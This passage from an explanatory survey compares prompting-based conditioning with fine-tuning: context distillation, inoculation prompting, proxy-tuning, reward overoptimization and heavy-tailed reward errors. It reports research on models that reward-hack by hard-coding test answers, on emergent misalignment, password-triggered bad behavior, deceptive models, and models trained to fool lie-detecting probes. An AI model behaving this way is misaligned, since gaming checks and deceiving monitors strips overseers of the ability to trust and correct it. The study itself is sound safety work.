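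Radevski and colleagues used this objective to train both their steering tokens, which leave the model's weights unchanged, and their LoRA adapters, which change them. They collected 50,000 prompts for each behavior. During training, they flattened the teacher's and student's predicted probabilities so that the student would match the teacher on less likely words as well as the most likely one. For a single behavior, the tokens worked as well as the written instruction.

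Merging adapters combined behaviors poorly. Training a separate model for each combination would avoid merging, but Radevski and colleagues point out that $N$ behaviors have $2^N$ possible combinations, or over 32,000 for 15 behaviors.

The main saving is in the context. Reading or writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on one takes about 6. Suppose a developer distills a 2,000-token prompt using 50,000 questions, each of which comes to 500 tokens with its answer. For each question, the teacher processes 2,500 tokens and the student trains on 500, for a total of 8,000 operations per parameter. Every later request saves 4,000, so distillation pays for itself after 100,000 requests. (If the program already stores the processed prompt and reuses it, each request saves much less.)

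Distillation also removes the text that a user could tell the model to ignore. In *Open Character Training*, where fine-tuning began with a similar step, the fine-tuned personas were more robust than prompted ones to instructions to drop the role.

But once a prompt has been distilled into the weights, the developer can no longer change the behavior by editing a sentence. xAI was able to fix Grok by removing a few lines from its instructions. If those lines had been distilled into the weights, xAI would have had to reload an older model or train again.

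The student also learns only from the questions in its training set. If the prompt contains facts, the questions have to cover the ways people will use them. Otherwise the student may learn that A is B but be unable to infer that B is A, as happened with the fine-tuned models in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues.

### Adding a prompt during training, then removing it

Sometimes the same training examples contain both good and bad behavior, so a developer can't simply delete the bad examples. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behavior to the training data, then leaves that instruction out when people use the model. Two groups published the idea under the same title in October 2025.

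In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math problems answered in Spanish and in all capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When they instead added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model answered in English when tested without it, but still often used capitals.

In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered in Spanish about 60 percent of the time and in French about 40 percent. When the Spanish prompt was added to only the Spanish half of the training data, the model reliably answered in French.

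Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by making the trait less surprising. Next-token training raises a token's score in proportion to one minus the probability the model already gives it. If a model begins an answer in Spanish 0.1 percent of the time by default and 98 percent of the time when told that it always speaks Spanish, the prompt reduces that factor about fiftyfold, from 0.999 to 0.02. The prompt does not make the capital letters more likely, so training still teaches those at nearly full strength.

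The same reasoning applies to emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on something like insecure code makes a model broadly malicious. If the training prompt says "You are a malicious, evil assistant," the model can fit the insecure code without changing its default character. This sentence greatly reduced misalignment from three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task. For the insecure code, a prompt saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error also worked, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors did not.

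Tan and colleagues tested the explanation by teaching a Qwen model new associations. They trained it to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice." Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in the other paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, also found that prompts worked better if they drew out the bad behavior more strongly before training, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case, which is harder to explain, they trained a base version of Qwen 2 7B entirely on programs that cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. None of their four prompts had made the original model cheat, yet all of them reduced cheating after training, and with two of them the model solved more problems honestly than it had before any training.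 The model may have learned to follow the instruction early in training, after which the cheating was no longer surprising.

The choice of prompt can be delicate. In a test with users who proposed answers to math problems, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's tendency to agree with wrong answers. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. On the other hand, Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance on the trained tasks when they added inoculation prompts to data without the bad behavior, so a developer need not know exactly which examples are bad. (One of those models did become worse at following instructions in general.)

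### Where inoculation fails

An inoculation prompt resembles the "bad" marker of Korbak and colleagues and carries the same risk, because the model has learned to misbehave in one context and a similar context can bring the behavior back. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still make it broadly malicious, although that sentence never appeared in training. In the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the version of GPT-4.1 that misbehaved under Grok's instructions had also been inoculated.

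*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found that inoculated models still showed the unwanted trait to a substantial degree when given the inoculation prompt. One of its remedies ties the trait to a password. The training data includes an instruction to behave badly only when a certain token is present, and some good examples also carry the inoculation prompt, so that the prompt alone no longer signals bad behavior. In six test settings, either the prompt or the password alone produced much less of the trait than the two together. A developer could then block the password, though anyone who learned it and got past the block could still elicit the trait.

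*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a different weakness. In its experiments on emergent misalignment, the inoculation prompts often failed to elicit the trait, perhaps because the model refused the harmful request. When the model refuses, it still assigns the bad examples low probability, so training on them strongly changes its default behavior. The best of ten rephrasings, "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor," worked better, but no prompt works well for a trait the model does not yet have. The paper proposes using adapters instead of prompts.

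### Adding a small model's fine-tuning to a larger model

Fine-tuning a very large model is expensive, and a developer may not have access to its weights. Proxy-tuning, also known as emulated fine-tuning, tunes a small model instead and applies the change to the large one during sampling. If $z$ stands for a model's raw scores for the next token, the sampler uses

$$z_{\text{large}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{small, tuned}}-z_{\text{small, untuned}})$$

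Proxy-tuning has the same form as guidance, but it compares the predictions of two sets of weights on the same input, whereas guidance compares one model's predictions under two inputs. In both, $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a user can change it without retraining.

Suppose the small model opens with a clarifying question 10 percent of the time before tuning and 60 percent after. Tuning multiplied the odds by 13.5. If the large model opens with one 20 percent of the time, then $\alpha=1$ raises this to 77 percent, and $\alpha=0.5$ raises it to 48 percent.

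The theory is exact for whole replies. If KL-penalized fine-tuning has reached its optimum, the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the untuned model's is proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by that ratio gives the distribution it would have if it were tuned on the same reward.

However, the sampler works one token at a time, so the small model's scores reflect how the small model would finish the reply. Suppose both models start a math problem with algebra half the time and with a diagram the other half. The small model succeeds with algebra 10 percent of the time and with diagrams 40 percent, so tuning it to be correct makes it use diagrams four times as often as algebra. The large model succeeds with algebra 90 percent of the time and with diagrams 60 percent. If the same 4-to-1 ratio is applied to the large model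 and nothing else changes, its success rate falls from 75 to 66 percent. The method should therefore work better for manner and format, where the two models need similar corrections, than for strategy, where their abilities differ.

The token-swapping experiment in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* suggests that a tuned model's choices at a few tokens can give a base model most of the benefit of tuning. But the two models were the same size, so the result does not show that a large model can use a small one's corrections.

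Proxy-tuning needs the large model's raw scores and, in its simple form, models that share a vocabulary. It also runs three models for every token, which adds about 20 percent to the computation when two 7-billion-parameter models run alongside a 70-billion-parameter one.

### What each combination keeps

| Combination | Kept from conditioning | Kept from fine-tuning | Given up |
|---|---|---|---|
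| Quality labels or scores | A new choice for each request, and lessons from bad examples | A stronger response to the condition than an ordinary prompt usually gets | Any assurance that nobody can request the bad behavior |
| Context distillation | A target written in plain words | A default that needs no prompt and leaves none to override | Quick editing, and easy mixing with other behaviors |
| Inoculation prompting | One sentence to mark what the model should not absorb | The wanted skill as a default | Safety under prompts that resemble the inoculation |
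| Proxy-tuning | Fixed weights in the large model, and an adjustable strength | Learning from demonstrations or preferences | The large model's own judgment of which approach suits it |

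## Is a conditioned model safer than one optimized against a reward?

A model conditioned on good behavior draws on things people have done, while optimization against a reward favors whatever scores well, including replies that score well only because the reward is wrong. Conditioning therefore looks safer for ordinary requests, but its advantage shrinks as requests become more extreme. A model conditioned on a high score can exploit the same errors in the reward as one trained to maximize that score.

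### The case for conditioning

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) make the fullest case for conditioning in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treat a language model as a predictor of the world that infers what circumstances would have produced the text so far and predicts what comes next. They propose asking it for the most useful things people might write, such as the results of AI safety research. They consider this the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from a language model.

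Hubinger and colleagues' main reason is that prediction is a simple goal. Even for a machine that already understands the world, "predict the next token" takes far less to specify than "satisfy human preferences." They worry about deceptive models, which have some other goal and behave well during training only so they can pursue it later. If training favors simple solutions, it could easily favor a deceptive model with a simple goal over one that has to encode human preferences. The deceptive model would have much less advantage over an honest predictor.

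This argument is theoretical and depends on assumptions about which solutions training favors. Hubinger and colleagues want interpretability tools that can check whether a given model really is a predictor.

Even an honest predictor responds only to what its prompt shows, and the prompt may be false. When Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When the heading also presented the text as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research organization, the model announced a full solution. The more credible source changed the prediction, but the researchers could not tell whether the new text was the model's best attempt at a solution or only a prediction of what such a report would claim.

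### When the likeliest author is a dangerous AI

To predict an unusually good piece of work, a model has to estimate who could have produced it. An exceptionally strong game of chess probably came from exceptional human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a computer by 2022. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same shift in other kinds of work as AI improves, and some of the AIs whose work a model predicts may be hostile to people.

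Suppose a model gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hostile superintelligent AI already exists and would publish a fake solution to some research problem. If people have a 1 in 100 chance of publishing a real solution by the date in the prompt, the fake accounts for about 1 percent of the cases that fit the prompt. If people have only a 1 in a million chance, the fake accounts for about 99 percent. Even a model that isn't superintelligent could do harm by roughly guessing what a manipulative AI would write.

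Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies:

- *Describe a world with less AI.* A prompt could say that a disaster has destroyed the chip factories. This lowers the chance that someone builds a hostile AI later, but not the chance that one already exists and has faked the evidence.
- *Ask for small pieces.* People could plausibly finish each piece in a short time. But putting each answer into the next prompt makes the whole sequence improbable again, since years of research would seem to have appeared overnight.
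- *Ask for less.* They conclude that conditioning cannot safely produce work beyond what any conceivable human society could do.

Their evidence that models predict AI authors is one sample, in which a version of GPT-3.5 ended an article about AI by attributing it to "an AI writer". They acknowledge that fine-tuning may have biased that model toward calling itself an AI. They offer no experiment in which a prompt for excellent work produced the output of a hostile AI.

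### Does RLHF act like conditioning?

Hubinger and colleagues also propose the *RLHF conditioning hypothesis*, that a model trained with RLHF is still a predictor, but one conditioned on something like the text being written by a very helpful author. If that is true, the safety case for predictors would apply to many chatbots.

They find this plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail. First, a model that predicts people needs some machinery for planning toward goals, and reinforcement learning could repurpose that machinery so that the model itself pursues reward. Second, RLHF has to store the condition in the weights, whereas a prompt supplies it as input. If the condition is too complicated, a simple goal combined with the ability to work out what earns reward might be easier to learn.

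Even if the hypothesis is true, the reward does not determine which condition the model learns. A model that learns "This is a very helpful AI" could earn the same reward in training as one that learns "This is an AI pretending to be helpful."

The Bayesian result from Korbak and colleagues supports the hypothesis because the ideal outcome of RLHF with a KL penalty is the original model updated on evidence. But real training only approximates that outcome, and the reward model that provides the evidence may be wrong.

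*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how much such errors matter. Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments. They then optimized language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

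The gold reward rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy reward kept rising. For reinforcement learning, it followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, for example, the gold reward peaks at about 7 nats from the original model, and by 55 nats the whole gain is gone. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. The larger of two language models gained less from the optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

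Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, it raised the proxy reward at any given distance from the original model, but not the gold reward. The penalty therefore did no more for true quality than stopping the training earlier. (They caution that this result could be sensitive to training settings.)

This agrees with the Bayesian result. Among all policies at a given KL divergence, the tilted distribution has the highest average proxy reward. A run that gets closer to this distribution therefore gets more of whatever the reward model measures, including its errors.

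Hubinger and colleagues think Gao's finding is largely separate from their hypothesis, which concerns how a trained model generalizes rather than how much reward it earns. They suspect that any limit on KL divergence, including early stopping, has much the same effect as an explicit penalty.

More recent experiments test the hypothesis more directly by examining whether fine-tuning selects a character that the model could already portray. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found a "toxic persona" behind emergent misalignment. The original GPT-4o already contained that persona, which suggests that fine-tuning selected it. Their experiment with o3-mini is the most relevant to RLHF because reward, rather than examples, made the model malicious.

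The success of inoculation prompting also fits the hypothesis.

Some results do not look like pure selection. Selecting a default character should not make a model less consistent at playing other personas, but in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, even training on secure code did. Selection also should not add new abilities, but long reinforcement learning on hard problems sometimes seems to. On balance, the evidence favors the view that persona selection is a large part of what short fine-tuning does. It is much less informative about the long reinforcement learning that leading companies use, which would give a model the most opportunity to start pursuing reward for its own sake.

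### Selecting high scores also selects errors

If a measured score is true quality plus an error, a high score is evidence of both high quality and an error that raised the score. Gao and colleagues give the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and bell-shaped. If the two vary equally, a reply that scores 4 points above average is, on average, 2 points better than usual and 2 points overrated. Asking for higher scores therefore still gives better replies, but quality rises only half as much as the score.

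Rare, large errors are worse. Suppose that 10 percent of a model's replies have a quality of at least 1, 1 percent have at least 2, and so on, with each further point ten times rarer. A judge scores them correctly, except that it gives 10 extra points to one reply in 1,000, regardless of quality. The table shows what happens if we condition on a minimum score:

| Minimum score | Share of replies that are misjudged | Average true quality | KL (nats) |
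|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.11 | 0 |
| 1 | 1% | 1.10 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 9% | 1.93 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.61 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 91% | 0.47 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.16 | 6.9 |

Quality peaks at a minimum score of 2, then falls almost to its starting level as the minimum rises further. Each step up leaves a tenth as many good replies, but all the bad replies that were mistakenly scored high still qualify. Limiting the KL divergence would be a crude safeguard here, because most of the drop in quality happens within the last 0.7 nats.

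At a moderate distance of 4.5 nats, KL-penalized fine-tuning on the same score does much worse than conditioning. About 73 percent of its replies would be misjudged, and the average quality would be only 0.28, against 1.93 for conditioning. The exponential weighting makes a reply with 10 extra points about 2,700 times more likely relative to others of the same quality, while conditioning on a minimum score gives a reply that scores 12 no advantage over one that scores 2.

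*Take 13 RLHF bad conditioning good*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a high score that people still regularly achieve leaves less room for exploiting the raters than the highest score available. It adds that exploitation grows as the requested score becomes more extreme, and that the highest-scoring policies are a problem whichever method finds them.

In the example, stronger fine-tuning has the advantage that it never lowers the average quality. The exponential of quality plus error is the exponential of quality times the exponential of error, so if quality and error are independent, better replies always gain relative to worse ones. This is no longer guaranteed if the errors favor bad replies, for instance if the judge gives flattering replies higher scores.

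Best-of-N sampling is the nearest thing to a test of conditioning on a high score. With N = 1,000, it keeps roughly the top 0.1 percent of replies. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward rose and then fell here too, following $d(\alpha-\beta d)$. They chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model to get the same proxy reward, but the two methods had similar gold rewards at equal proxy rewards, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak gold reward.

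Gao and colleagues did not test models trained to produce a requested score, such as Decision Transformer. They suggest testing these models by requesting each proxy score in turn and measuring the gold reward.

DPO is also prone to over-optimization, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold reward. Correcting for the length of replies did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

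There is also a limit that applies to every method. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified setting in which the true reward of each possible reply is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that no policy, however it uses the data, can raise the average true reward by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

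Here $K$ is the KL divergence from the original model in nats, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. If $p$ is 1 percent, 300,000 comparisons justify moving about 8.7 nats from the original model, and ten times as many justify only 2.3 nats more. Beyond these limits, the data contain too little information about which replies are better.

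Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in results for both best-of-N and a tilted distribution. The amount of preference data therefore constrained both methods in the same way in these experiments.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In the example with the judge, no error exceeds 10 points, so a minimum score of 12 would start selecting for quality again, though only among misjudged replies. If errors have no upper limit, raising the minimum score may never have this effect.

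*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes *heavy-tailed* reward errors, where the chance of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential. It proves that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model.

Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so that one reply in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such replies 1 percent of the time raises the average score by about 15 points and is only 0.15 nats from the original model. A policy that gives replies scoring above a million once in 100,000 times raises the average by the same amount and is only 0.0003 nats away. If these high scores come from scoring errors, almost every reply is as good as before, and the average quality has not improved.

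With a light-tailed score, this trick requires a large KL divergence. If the chance of a score above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, giving replies that score above 1,000 one percent of the time would raise the average by 10 points but require about 10 nats of divergence. Using higher, rarer scores would not reduce the divergence needed for the same gain.

So we cannot rely on a KL penalty when errors are heavy-tailed. In the idealized case, the tilted distribution does not exist, because its normalizing sum is infinite at every penalty strength. A real model has only finitely many possible replies, so its sum is finite, but a few extreme errors could still dominate it. Kwa and colleagues note that these low-divergence policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training determines whether a model ends up with one.

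They prove a similar result for conditioning on a score above $t$. If the score's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the average quality of the selected replies returns to the original model's average as $t$ grows. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, average quality grows without limit, provided quality has no upper limit. The tail of the error therefore matters more than the choice between conditioning and a KL penalty.

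Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked bell-shaped, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with extreme scores, using a method designed for attacks on chatbots. Using the best text they found for one reply in 100 would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Catastrophic failure looks unlikely for those two models, but light-tailed rewards only suggest, and don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Other rewards, such as trading profits, are known to be heavy-tailed. Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but a trading program would then have no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

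Light tails alone are not enough to prevent a decline. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors also depend on quality, because light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not cause the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

In one example, a judge's scores are right on average at every level of quality. They are exact for very good and very bad replies, but noisy for replies within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores therefore go mostly to mediocre replies that the judge has overrated. However high a score we require, the average quality of the selected replies stays less than one standard deviation above the original average.

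### Can a fine-tuned model "fight" its overseers?

Some defenders of conditioning make a stronger claim about the model itself, not just its replies. They argue that fine-tuning against a reward can give a model its own goals, which it may pursue by hiding its reasoning or misleading the people who inspect it. A predictor may write a liar's words, they say, but its training penalizes any bias in its predictions, so nothing pushes it to conceal how it makes them.

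In one of their thought experiments, a probe reads a model's activations to detect lies. Developers reward the model whenever the probe detects no lie, and the model learns to fool the probe. They then train a second model only to predict the first one's replies. The second model writes the same text, but it was never rewarded for fooling the probe, so the probe might still work on it.

Critics reply that both models take the same actions, with the same consequences. They also doubt that conditioning avoids goal-directed behavior. The most useful replies in a dataset tend to come from people pursuing goals, so a model asked for useful replies will imitate such people whether it is conditioned or optimized against a reward. On this view, a model's safety depends on its final output distribution, regardless of the method that produced it.

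The critics are right that if two models gave the same replies with the same probabilities to every possible input, their users would face the same risks. Context distillation changes a model's weights to reproduce what a prompted model would do, so we can infer little about safety from the procedure alone. But developers can compare models only on the inputs they try. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues studied models that looked safe until a prompt contained a hidden trigger.

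The thought experiment identifies a real difference inside the models, but training against the probe causes that difference. Ordinary RLHF rewards only the text, so it does not directly teach a model to fool a probe. A developer who wants to keep a probe reliable could fine-tune without including it in the reward.

A predictor without goals could be dangerous in other ways. *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*, a post that defends such systems, argues that they could provide extreme capability without anyone first having to aim a powerful optimizer at human values. But it also warns that people could misuse them, and it calls a sufficiently strong one riskier than nuclear weapons. A commenter adds that such a system could escape control by accident.

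Neither side of this debate offers an experiment. One could train two models to give nearly the same replies, one with a reward and the other by predicting the first model's text. One could then compare how well the same probes work on each model and how each behaves on unfamiliar prompts.
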